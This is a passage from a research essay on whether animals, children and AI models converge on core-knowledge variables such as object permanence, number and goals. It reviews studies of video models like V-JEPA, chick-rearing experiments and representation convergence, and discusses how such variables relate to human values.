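Ratio-based error is not inevitable, though. *Quantum spin models for numerosity perception* (2022) points out that the simplest model, which just counts the items in a region, does not produce Weber's law. If such a counter has a small, independent chance of missing each item, its error grows with the square root of the set's size, so a set four times as large has only twice the error. At a fixed ratio, large sets would then be easier to compare than small ones. The shared pattern is therefore more specific than a general tendency to do worse with more items, and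 it still needs an explanation. It may also be less exact than textbooks suggest. In *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, Testolin and McClelland (2020) reexamined data from two studies often cited as evidence for the law and questioned whether it holds.

The limit on small numbers may have a similar source. In *A unified account of numerosity perception*, Cheyette and Piantadosi assume that the perceiver makes the best use of limited information, and from this they derive near-perfect accuracy up to four and steadily growing error above it. If they are right, one system could produce the pattern that other researchers attribute to two. But it's hard to see how this would explain why the rhesus monkeys failed to choose eight pieces of apple over three. The ratio formula with a Weber fraction of 0.2 predicts that they would almost never get that wrong.

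*Endogenous precision of the number sense* (Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, 2026) provides direct evidence that how precisely people represent number depends on their circumstances. People estimated or compared numbers drawn from narrower or wider ranges. They were less precise when the range was wider, though not in proportion to its width, and the relation differed between the two tasks. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford explain this as a trade-off between the reward for accuracy and the resources it requires. Kulveit predicts this sort of dependence on pressures. However, the finding concerns only the precision of the representation. People were representing number in both tasks, and their reasons for having that variable at all could still lie in the world.

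Raising fish so that they see large shoals as often as small ones could test whether their code for number adapts within a lifetime or was fixed by evolution. The code should become less dependent on ratio if it adapts, and stay the same if it is fixed.

### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further than Kulveit, arguing that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. For example, a learner with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and someone on a remote island who has never come across a laptop will have no concept of one. Similar constraints and goals also matter, and their effect is easier to see in a small game.

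In one example game, a board has 36 squares, each black or white at random. The player moves a cursor and flips squares, and scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could use 72 separate rules, one for each square and colour. A program under pressure to be short needs only four, because it can treat each half of the board as one thing. So the abstraction appears only under pressure to keep the program short. If the points were instead for white squares round the edge and black squares in the middle, an otherwise identical player would divide the board into edge and middle instead of top and bottom. If the natural abstraction hypothesis applies only to learners with the same senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners agree.

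The objection works against loose statements of the hypothesis, but the game is an unusual world. If each square's starting colour is independent of the others, no part of the board carries information about any other part, so the only natural latent is a constant. "Top half" is useful to one player because of how that player scores, not because it summarizes anything on the board.

An abstraction can be useful without being unique. It is useful if it helps some learner with some task, so there are as many useful abstractions as there are tasks. It is unique if any two learners must share it, up to a change of labels, whenever they make the same predictions and summarise them without unnecessary information. The shape and path of a rigid body come close to being unique. Number is useful, but it is one of many quantities that two views of a flock have in common. The goals of other animals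 are certainly useful to potential prey, but that doesn't show that the abstraction is unique.

Other players' goals can also become part of the world that a learner has to predict. One reader of the essay pointed out that if both players used the same board, each would have to anticipate the other's moves and so would have a reason to learn both ways of dividing the board.

Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, put a similar objection to Wentworth, using Wentworth's own example of a gas. Pressure may be a good summary for people who care about large-scale patterns, but someone might care about where one particular particle is. Wentworth replied that this person should still track pressure, temperature and volume, because chaos destroys any other information that could help predict where the particle will be much later. But he agreed that the available summaries depend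 on what an observer can detect, so an observer with different senses might have different ones.

Wentworth's main reply is that these differences matter less as learners become more capable. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they came to use both concepts anyway. A player who finds out only late in a game what counts as winning has reason to learn about whatever is likely to matter. In answer to *Abstractions are not Natural*, he adds that a learner can avoid natural abstractions by simulating every detail, which is correct but takes a great deal of computation, or by using a poor summary, which takes little computation but gives wrong answers. Reasoning that is both correct and efficient has to use natural abstractions. One of the replies to Kulveit makes the related point that pressures to predict well and to save resources apply to practically every learner. If those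 two pressures are enough to make learners agree, Kulveit's hypothesis and Wentworth's make much the same predictions.

I find this persuasive for very capable learners, but it gives less support to the argument from animals. Wentworth also says that weaker or narrower learners use only some of the natural abstractions, and that such learners select similar ones when they have similar senses and goals. Chicks and guppies are narrow learners, so premise 3 is at best partly true for animals. Even on Wentworth's account, the world may determine which abstractions are available, while the likeness of chicks and children may help to explain why both use these particular ones.

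### What would separate the two views

Wentworth has said that it would count against his hypothesis if two capable learners in the same surroundings formed different abstractions because their goals or constraints differed. Animals can't provide a clean version of this test, but there is some early evidence from machines. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* reports that models trained on entirely different tasks in one world developed similar representations of it, but that certain tasks disrupted the addition of new entities.

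The best animals to test would be ones whose senses are unlike ours. Kulveit expects learners that rely on sonar or smell to form different abstractions from those that rely on sight. Bats use sonar, but they would be a poor choice because they may have inherited the same core knowledge as other mammals. A web-building spider that finds its prey mainly by vibration would be better. If it expected a struggling insect to still be there after the web stopped moving, neither ancestry nor similar senses would easily explain why it shared that expectation with a child, although both species would still have faced pressure to catch food.

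Changing the learner's world instead of the learner gives limited evidence for choosing between the two hypotheses. Both predict that a flexible learner will not learn that objects persist if it is raised where they do not. The chicks raised in the unnatural world were not flexible in this respect, so their results support neither hypothesis.

A more practical test uses Wentworth's claim that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, so that even weak learners should not use a continuum of them. Experimenters could measure how far each species' choices depend on number, total area and outline. If Wentworth is right, the species should fall into a few distinct groups. If Kulveit is right, we might expect the balance among these cues to vary gradually with diet and habitat, with fish that join shoals relying more on number and animals that compare meals relying more on amount.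 Finding groups would prove little, because related species could be similar through shared ancestry alone. A gradual spread would be harder for Wentworth to explain, and researchers could look for it in the vertebrates they already study.

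## Whether artificial learners find the same variables

Premise 4 is that artificial learners find the variables that core knowledge represents. Shared ancestry can't explain why a computer program and a chick would represent the same variables. Programs are also easier to study than animals, because experimenters can choose everything a program learns from and record all its internal activity.

Experimenters look for these variables in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions. They can compare a model's prediction errors on possible and impossible events. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a variable from the model's internal activity. Or they can test whether the model's own predictions depend on the variable. A successful probe shows only that the internal activity contains information about the variable, which the model may never use.

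### Surprise in a video model

V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, is trained on short clips with large blocks missing. One network, the encoder, turns the rest of each clip into lists of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, uses that representation to predict the representation of the missing blocks. The correct answer comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that receives the whole clip. Because the model doesn't have to reproduce pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details. It gets no labels, and its design has no built-in concept of objects.

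Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted violation of expectation to this model. They gave it the start of a clip and measured how far its prediction was from what came next:

surprise = ‖ p(f(past)) − g(future) ‖₁

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor, g is the slowly updated copy, and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences. For each pair of clips, the model was scored as right if its average surprise was higher for the impossible one, so random guessing would score 50%.

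The best version of V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which use computer-generated clips, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed events. A similar model that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models of the time did barely better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge.

These are best-case scores, since the experimenters chose whichever length of "past" worked best for each property. They also tested smaller versions, which had learned only from online tutorial videos, property by property:

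| Property | Test set | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects persist when hidden | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects persist when hidden | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Objects persist when hidden | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Objects move on unbroken paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
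| Objects are solid | GRASP and InfLevel | No significant gain | |

V-JEPA's failure on solidity in InfLevel means little, because viewers need to see an earlier clip that introduces the objects, and the model did not see it. GRASP does not have this problem, but V-JEPA also showed no significant gain on collisions there. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects interact too rarely in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself. V-JEPA's successes all concern single objects. Solidity involves two, and it is also the property for which evidence from chicks is missing.

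V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every property considered when trained on 128 hours of tutorials, but a model trained only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance. So the training objective does not produce these expectations from just any video of objects.

#### A harder test

IntPhys 2 is a later set of clips with moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstacles. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used it to compare four models, two of which had learned from cameras on the heads of three young children:

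| Learner | Training videos | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from the children's cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The children's cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| People | | 96% |

Thousands of times more video made no visible difference, and neither did video closer to what a child sees. Su and colleagues point out that 472 hours is much less than a child experiences and that the recordings leave out the child's own movements. They also found that a model's surprise rose and fell in nearly the same way for both clips in a pair, so tiny differences determined which clip counted as more surprising.

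Probes do slightly better than measures of surprise. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes of several video generators and encoders scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. The models therefore contain some information about whether an event is possible, but much less than the 98% score on the original IntPhys suggests.

#### Surprise at the wrong thing

A model can also score well because impossible events happen to be harder to predict for some other reason. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with a ball that drops towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stops at platform height or keeps falling:

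| | Above a platform | Above a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The ball stops | Possible | Impossible |
| The ball keeps falling | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether it was above a gap or a platform. Its error was therefore higher for the impossible event above a gap, as it should be, but higher for the possible event above a platform. With one fixed cut-off for calling an event impossible, accuracy was 81% above gaps and 27% above platforms. If the experimenters had tested only gaps, they could have concluded that the model predicts that unsupported things will fall. V-JEPA's 98% on that property in GRASP may therefore need to be checked with platforms too.

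Critics of the drawbridge experiment similarly worried that infants might have preferred the longer movement. As another safeguard, *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's error rises where and when the violation occurs, which the total error for the whole clip can't show.

### What a model keeps of a hidden object

A model's surprise at the end of a clip is indirect evidence of what it predicted while the object was out of sight. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested those predictions directly in V-JEPA 2. In its animations, a ball rolls along a row, and at some point the strip containing its path is removed from the model's input. The paper tested whether the model's prediction for the hidden strip was closer to a version in which the ball rolled on or one in which it had vanished. The two versions were identical outside the strip.

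At the moment the ball was hidden, one size of the model made predictions closer to the version of the scene with the ball in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, it did so in none. The ball disappeared just as quickly from the predictions of the smaller and larger models. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the models' predictions still included it in 13% to 41% of scenes on average, depending on model size. A program that copied the last thing in view would have scored 97% or 98%.

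The encoder still had the information. When a ball went into a box that then closed, a probe could decode the box's contents from the encoder's activity with at least 91% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The same probe detected the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after that. The predictions kept a faint trace of the hidden ball, but it was too weak to bring them closer to the version with the ball. The learner therefore has the information needed for a variable but barely uses it.

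Xie and Alanwar suggest that V-JEPA 2's training may be responsible. The blocks hidden in a training clip stay hidden throughout, while their surroundings stay visible, so the model can often fill a gap from what is next to it at the same instant and seldom needs information from earlier in the clip. When the experimenters also hid a random 90% of the surroundings, as in the original training, one size of the model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two sizes did not.

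Further training changed the result quickly:

- After 3,000 training steps on animations of balls in boxes, the share of scenes in which the model kept the contents of a box rose from 5% to 100%.
- After training on ordinary videos in which blocks disappeared partway through, the model kept a hidden ball for longer, but mostly as if it had stopped where it was last seen.
- After 16,000 more steps with blocks missing for the whole clip, on different videos, models kept a moving object for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds.

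This kind of model can learn that hidden things persist, but whether it does depends on its data and what its training rewards, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis would predict. Training with boxes raised the score on the original IntPhys from 84% to 93%. Training without boxes raised that score by a similar amount, but did not improve how the model handled the contents of boxes. A better score on IntPhys is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to represent hidden objects.

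Other designs had the same weakness. VideoMAE retained almost no information about hidden objects. Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts the next piece of a video, kept track of a stationary hidden object for over two seconds but lost track of one inside a moving container. Chicks in the virtual chambers clearly preferred the correct screen for a minute. That comparison is unfair for models that process only a few seconds of video, but even within those seconds they did worse than a baseline that copies the last view.

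#### Teaching permanence to video generators

A video generator has to show what happens when a hidden object comes back into view, so its mistakes are easy to see. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 small programs that animate hidden, falling and colliding objects. They fine-tuned a model on 1.5 million of these animations and compared it with 13 other systems. Twenty people watched the first half of a clip and then chose between two systems' versions of the second half.

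The fine-tuned model ranked third overall among the 14 systems. It ranked first or third in the three groups of tests about hidden objects, but second, fifth and eighth in the three about solidity. Garrido and colleagues found a similar gap between hidden objects and solidity in V-JEPA, which suggests that solidity is harder for these systems to learn. But the individual rankings are rough, because there were only 361 comparisons and the raters also judged whether the motion looked natural and matched a written description.

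Some of the other systems' mistakes are more informative. In one test, three balls rolled into a tunnel, and Google's Gemini Omni Flash showed four coming out. In another, a ball was hidden under a cup on a turntable, which then moved the cup to the back. Seedance 2.5, a commercial generator, showed the table turning correctly but then showed the wrong cup being lifted, the one now at the front. Like Cosmos, it failed when a container carried the hidden object to a new place.

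The fine-tuned model's success is weak evidence for premise 4, which is about what learners find without being taught, because the model learned from the same 150 programs that produced the exam. Its results show that people can train a system to respect permanence in such scenes, which would be useful even if premise 4 were false.

### Learning from a child's view

Models learn more from children's head-camera videos when trained with a different objective. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 868 hours of such video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. The model receives one full frame and a tenth of the patches of a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the few patches show how things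 have moved. To combine them, the model has to infer which parts of the scene move together.

To find objects, the experimenters pretend that one small patch has moved and check which other parts of the predicted picture move with it. On a benchmark that defines objects as separate, bounded things, this method worked about as well as systems trained on many pictures in which people had outlined the objects. Four-month-olds treated the two visible ends of a rod as one object only when the ends moved together, so the model and the infants seem to rely on the same evidence. This is the best support for premise 4 in any of these experiments, although it concerns cohesion, not permanence.

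The model also scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of simple physics, in which a hand pushes, lifts or pulls one or two objects. The test was fairly easy to pass, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. The test also did not cover object permanence, because a model that compares two frames has no memory of earlier frames.

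A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's videos did not do well on the physics test, although the original V-JEPA 2 did. Training on the same data can therefore lead to different results when the objective is different. The choice of objective should matter less than this if the world alone determined which variables a learner finds. Aw and colleagues' model did about as well on most tasks when it was trained on 132 hours of video from a single child.

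### Networks in a chick's surroundings

Comparisons between animals and networks are hard to interpret if the two have learned from different experiences. Justin Wood's group therefore built virtual copies of the chambers where it raises chicks. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used results from 35 chicks that had spent their first week with one virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks had to recognise the object from 11 other ranges of angles. An earlier comparison, *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021), reports that the chicks averaged 69% correct on the new ranges and 79% on the familiar one.

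The experimenters moved a virtual camera around the chamber to record 10,000 images for each of four rearing conditions, then trained the networks on these images without labels. They next trained a probe to tell the chick's object from another one using the network's activity, and tested it on angles not used to train it. Scores ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, depending on the networks' learning method. Lee and colleagues point out that if a brain learns from ten images a second, a chick receives 864,000 in its first day, so networks may need no more data than chicks do.

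However, untrained networks did surprisingly well. One with ten layers scored 60.1%, and one with 34 layers scored 76.1%, which is higher than the chicks' average. Both were convolutional networks, with a structure modelled on the visual cortex of animals. Training raised the smaller network to 88.9% but added only 4.2 percentage points to the larger one. A good part of the agreement between chicks and networks therefore comes from the structure that people built into the networks.

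The probes also had an advantage over the chicks, because they received labelled images of both objects, while each chick had seen only one object and received no labels. Pandey and colleagues reasonably treat a probe as a measure of what information is easy to read from a network. A chick's preference measures something different, so similar numbers do not imply similar abilities.

Transformers, the type of network behind V-JEPA, have less of this built-in structure. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports that they too could learn to recognise objects from views from the chicks' chambers. All these experiments test whether a network recognises an object in plain view, not whether a network raised like a chick would expect a hidden object to persist.

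#### Training on retinal waves

Wood and colleagues had proposed that networks might benefit from a "prenatal" phase. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tried a version of this by simulating the waves of activity in an unhatched chick's retina and training small transformers on up to 160,000 images of the waves. The transformers learned similar representations for images less than a third of a second apart, and different representations for other images.

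Before training, the networks grouped pictures of objects by colour. After training only on waves, they grouped the pictures by shape, especially in the later layers, while the early layers responded to the angles of lines. Each layer also came to respond to a larger part of the image than the one before. Newborn animals' visual systems have all three features.

So a general learner can acquire a bias towards shape without being given any pictures of objects. This makes it more plausible that chicks could learn something about objects inside the egg, but grouping by shape is much less than object permanence. The implications for premise 4 are also unclear, because if natural selection shaped the waves, a network trained on them is learning from something the chick inherits.

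### Number without training

The evidence on number has the same problem as the evidence from convolutional networks and chicks. In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder studied a network that had learned to name the objects in photographs. When they showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots, almost a tenth of the units in its last image-processing layer each responded most strongly to one particular number. As in monkeys and crows, units that preferred larger numbers also responded to a wider range of numbers. Nobody had trained the network to deal with number, so its sensitivity to number seemed to have emerged from learning about the visual world.

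Xi Zhang and Xiaolin Wu objected in 2020 that the experimenters had used too few pictures for so many units. They argued that the same analysis would find number units in a network with random connections. In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported such units in untrained networks. They proposed that some units in an earlier layer respond more as the number of dots increases, while others respond less. A later unit that adds up both kinds of input with suitable weights can then respond most strongly to a number in between.

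An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so units of this kind aren't evidence that a network learned number from the world. Kim's explanation may also apply to animals. Some of the number neurons in chicks may signal only "fewer" or "more", and the explanation shows how a brain could build the other number neurons from cells like these.

Premise 4 does not strictly require learning. If almost any network that processes images represents approximate number, an AI system will probably have that variable too, but that would be because visual networks are alike, which counts against premise 3. A unit that responds to five dots may also have no effect on what the network does. To show that a network uses number, experimenters would have to change the activity of such units and see whether the network's judgements of quantity changed as well.

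### Goals

Researchers have run fewer tests for goals in models that learn without human text. The most direct comparison with infants uses the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of cartoons in which simple shapes move around a small enclosure. In one type of cartoon, a shape repeatedly goes to one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the shape goes either to the same object or to the same place. Gala Stojnić and colleagues reported in 2023 that 11-month-old infants expected the shape to go to the same object and expected shapes to take efficient routes. The neural networks they tested had been trained on similar cartoons but did not reproduce the infants' pattern.

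Those networks are old by the field's standards. Alice Hein and Klaus Diepold found in 2022 that a video transformer matched the infants' expectations more closely, but its errors suggested it was relying on quirks of the training cartoons. For example, an efficient route is usually a short one, so a model could do well on some of the tests by learning about distances.

In the model that Aw and colleagues trained on children's videos, some internal components consistently followed the hand when the model predicted how an object would move. The model had apparently learned that hands make things move, which is close to representing a source of motion. But in that test the model received the hand's new position as input, so it didn't have to predict where the hand would go and didn't need to represent what the person wanted.

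Like the chicks, the machines respond to things that move other things, but neither has clearly shown that it represents a goal. A useful experiment would repeat Csibra's test with a model trained only on children's videos, removing the obstacle and checking whether the model predicts that the agent will take the straight route.

### Models that learn from text and pictures

Large multimodal models can describe objects and goals in words, but they learned from words that people wrote. Yijiang Li and colleagues tested 230 models on CoreCognition, a set of questions about pictures and videos that they first released in 2024. The models did worse on abilities that children acquire early, such as object permanence, than on abilities that children acquire late. Larger models were better at the late abilities but had little or no advantage on many of the early ones.

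In a second test, Li and colleagues changed the details of a question so that the usual answer became wrong, and many models still gave the usual answer. This suggests that the models had learned what people tend to say about such scenes. Most of those models are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Zhang and colleagues considered using multimodal models to judge the videos in their 2026 study but decided against it, citing work from 2025 and 2026 on such models' weak grasp of permanence and physical change. This was a choice of method, and they did not test the newest models as judges. The video generators in the study are current, and some still make mistakes about hidden objects that are hard to imagine an adult making, such as the extra ball and the wrong cup.

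### Whether models are converging

Researchers can also ask whether models are becoming more alike in general, rather than looking for one variable at a time. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, trained on different kinds of data, are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real things on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world.

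Their main measure compares neighbours. A vision model receives about a thousand pictures, and a language model receives the captions. For each item i, let Aᵢ be the k pictures that the vision model represents as most similar to picture i, and Bᵢ the k captions that the language model represents as most similar to caption i. Then

alignment = average over i of |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| is the number of items that both sets contain. With k = 10 and a thousand items, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models were better aligned with vision models, and the highest scores were around 0.16. On average, then, the two models agreed on one or two of the ten nearest neighbours. This is far more than chance, but it leaves most of each model's neighbours unexplained, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score counts as high or low.

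The score also depends on which items are in the set. If a thousand pictures include only a dozen dogs, two models can give a dog much the same neighbours just by separating dogs from everything else. With ten thousand dogs, they would also have to place the same dogs close together. So a moderate score on a small, varied set may reflect little more than shared broad categories.

Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that common measures of similarity tend to give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall arrangement of items, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. This supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which models agree about which items are similar but not about how similar they are.

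The other problem is that two learners can produce the same output with very different variables inside, so agreement in what they do is weak evidence for premise 4. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues showed this in 2025 by comparing networks that draw the same picture. Some of the networks came from a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. In the network that drew a skull, single connections controlled sensible features, such as how far the mouth was open. In a network trained in the usual way to draw the same skull, changing one connection distorted several parts at once.

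### What people put into the data

A caption records what one person thought mattered in a picture. If people notice objects and agents but ignore shadows, their captions will reflect that. A language model trained on captions and a vision model trained on the pictures people chose to take could then agree because both reflect human attention. Both the Platonic representation hypothesis and the simple theory that the models copy human attention predict this agreement.

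Video without text reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a tutorial, somebody has pointed the camera at the important object, kept it in view and cut out the parts where nothing happens. V-JEPA learned much more from tutorials than from short clips of simple actions. This kind of help could be one reason, although there were also far more tutorials than clips. Recordings from cameras worn on children's heads are better, because nobody edits them for clarity. But a child still turns towards things that interest children, in rooms full of objects made for human hands.

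The virtual chambers and the simulated retinal waves go furthest towards removing human influence from the data, but human choices still enter through the networks' design and the tests. When Aw and colleagues move one patch and look for everything that moves with it, they have already decided what would count as an object. The model might have other variables, just as useful for prediction, that no one has thought to look for. Tests that start from the human list can show whether a model has our variables, but not whether they are the ones it relies on most. A fair test of premise 4 would first list the variables a model relies on most and only then compare them with core knowledge.

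### Agreement that small changes destroy

Image classifiers and people nearly always agree about ordinary photographs. But an attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects a classifier's answer can make the classifier label an apple as a toaster, using changes too small for people to notice. Whatever variable the classifier uses for apples matches the human one on ordinary pictures but differs from it on some nearly identical ones.

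Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make machine vision more like human vision. Human eyes move constantly and take in a scene at different levels of detail, so in *Ensemble everything everywhere* they gave a classifier several shifted copies of each image at different resolutions. They also combined the answers from different layers of the network. The classifier seemed unusually good at resisting attacks, in which an image is altered to fool it. When they altered an image to make the classifier more confident of a category, the result often looked to people like a member of that category, which normally does not happen. This suggested that a classifier with more human-like input would have more human-like variables.

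Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed that much of the apparent resistance came from the method's randomness, which made it harder for an attacker to calculate effective changes to an image. With better attacks, accuracy on altered images fell from 62% to 11% on one standard image set and from 48% to 14% on another. The recognisable images are still interesting, but the classifier's variables were much easier to manipulate than a person's.

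V-JEPA 2 is sensitive to milder changes, which people would not see as making a video more or less physically possible. Hristov and colleagues took videos of colliding and falling things and replaced every frame in each short stretch with a copy of a single frame, so that nothing happened. The model's error usually went up. When they instead shifted the colour by a constant amount, the error went down slightly.

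How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A classifier that sorts holiday photographs will almost never receive an image designed to fool it. But a system that searches many images or plans for the one that scores highest on "apple" is itself looking for such cases, and may find one that no person would call an apple.

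## From core knowledge to what people value

A machine that represented objects, quantities and agents as well as a child does might still lack the variables that human values are about. People value things like a particular friend's survival, a fair division of food or an animal's freedom from pain, and few value an object, a quantity or an agent as such. Core systems supply only some of the variables needed to represent each of these things.

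| What someone values | What core systems supply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A particular friend's survival | An individual that persists out of sight; an agent; a partner in a lasting bond | What makes this the same person over time; the difference between living and dead |
| A fair division | Recipients; roughly how much each one gets | Exact equality between large shares; what each recipient needs or deserves |
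| An animal's freedom from pain | A being that moves itself and pursues goals | Whether anything feels bad to the animal |

### What the core systems leave out

The object system is a reasonable start for keeping track of a friend, whose body moves along an unbroken path like any other object. But the system makes little use of information about what kind of thing it is tracking. In 1996, Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed infants two different toys coming out from behind a screen, one at a time. Twelve-month-olds expected to find two toys behind the screen, but ten-month-olds expected two only if they had seen both toys at once.

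Young infants may not apply the system fully to people. In 2004, Valerie Kuhlmeier, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds seemed to expect a block, but not a person, to move along an unbroken path.

Adults also disagree about what counts as a friend surviving. John Locke imagined a prince's memories passing into a cobbler's body, and held that the person in that body would then be the prince. Other philosophers think a person stays with their living body. Someone who agrees with Locke and someone who doesn't could track the same bodies equally well and still disagree about whether the prince had survived.

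Dividing things fairly takes more precision than the approximate number sense provides. By the ratio formula given earlier, someone with a Weber fraction of 0.17, the figure for the Mundurukú, would pick a pile of 21 nuts as larger than a pile of 20 only 58% of the time. People can still divide the nuts evenly without counting if they deal them out one at a time.

Dealing does not help with desert, meaning what people ought to get because of what they have done. Suppose Ana and Bea have baked twelve loaves. Ana worked for two hours and Bea for one, but Ana lives alone and Bea has two children to feed. Equal shares would be six loaves each. Dividing by hours worked would give Ana eight and Bea four, while dividing by household size would give Ana three and Bea nine. Ana and Bea can agree on all these facts and still disagree about which division is fair.

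Something like a sense of what people deserve appears early. Stephanie Sloane, Renée Baillargeon and David Premack reported in 2012 that 21-month-olds expected an adult to reward two people equally if both had done a chore, but not if one had done all the work. By that age, though, children have had almost two years of family life to learn from.

Pain is a different problem, because the core variables may not be enough to identify it, even in combination. A dog that receives only a paralysing drug before an operation moves no more than a dog under full anaesthetic, but it feels pain. A system that relies on movement and goals cannot tell the two dogs apart. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short research statement, gives "pain" and "cat" as abstractions that people tend to share, whereas people seem to disagree about how "freedom" applies. People may share the concept of pain partly because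 they have all felt it.

A learner that had never felt anything could still posit pain as the hidden cause of limping, crying and guarding a wound. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, could accept that this hidden cause is what people care about. Others would say that the learner had only found something that correlates with pain.

### How children go beyond core knowledge

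Carey has the most developed account of how such gaps might close. She calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A child first learns a set of symbols and how they are ordered or otherwise related, with little idea of what they mean. The child then works out an interpretation using concepts it already has.

Her main example is counting. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four", but give a handful of toys when asked for three. They learn what "one" means, then some months later "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that each word in the list means one more thing than the word before it. The object system supplies the small sets and the list supplies the order, but neither contains the whole numbers. This would explain why adults without a counting system have trouble with exact large quantities.

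Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that these steps need not lead to the whole numbers. A child who has noticed the pattern in the first few words could equally conclude that numbers eventually start again, like the hours on a clock. Children don't conclude this, so something else must guide them, perhaps an inborn bias or correction by adults. A machine with the same starting concepts but without that guidance might build a different concept of number.

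A learner with ten yes-or-no variables can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. If a later concept is defined by which of these situations it covers, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of them would be useless. Which of the others are worth having depends partly on how the learner lives. For example, fairness is of little use to an animal that never shares.

Carey also thinks that children sometimes replace a concept instead of adding to it. In her 1985 book *Conceptual Change in Childhood*, she argued that young children may think of death as a kind of sleep or as going away, and do not understand that the body stops working. They acquire something like the adult concept later, as they come to see the body as a set of organs that keep a person alive. If she is right, a four-year-old and an adult who both want a grandmother to stay alive are not hoping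 for quite the same thing, although their core systems are the same.

The core systems themselves keep working throughout life. What changes is the concept that people use when they think or talk about a question.

Spelke gives a larger role to combination, and has proposed that natural language lets people join concepts from separate core systems into new ones. On her account, a machine with the core variables and a good enough way of combining them could express what people value, though it would still have to find the right combinations. On Carey's account, it might also need to go through something like a child's conceptual changes. Premise 5 is easier to defend if Spelke is right.

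### Wanting different things from the same variable

Two learners can share a variable and have opposite preferences about it. Let h be 1 when someone helps another person and 0 when someone hinders them. A learner with the utility function u = h and a learner with u = −h both need to represent h, but they rank helping and hindering in opposite order.

Experiments with helpers and hinderers come close to testing this in animals and infants. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When infants could then reach for one of the two characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Infants showed no such preference when the object on the hill did not move by itself.

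Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and that infants might just like bouncing. In their version of the experiment, infants chose whichever character was paired with the bounce. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in that version did not point up the hill, so infants may not have understood what it was trying to do.

ManyBabies 4, a much larger replication, did not find the preference. Its 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, 567 of whom provided usable data. About 49% of infants who saw the climber chose the helper. In the control condition, about 56% chose the character that pushed an object up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later or does not exist.

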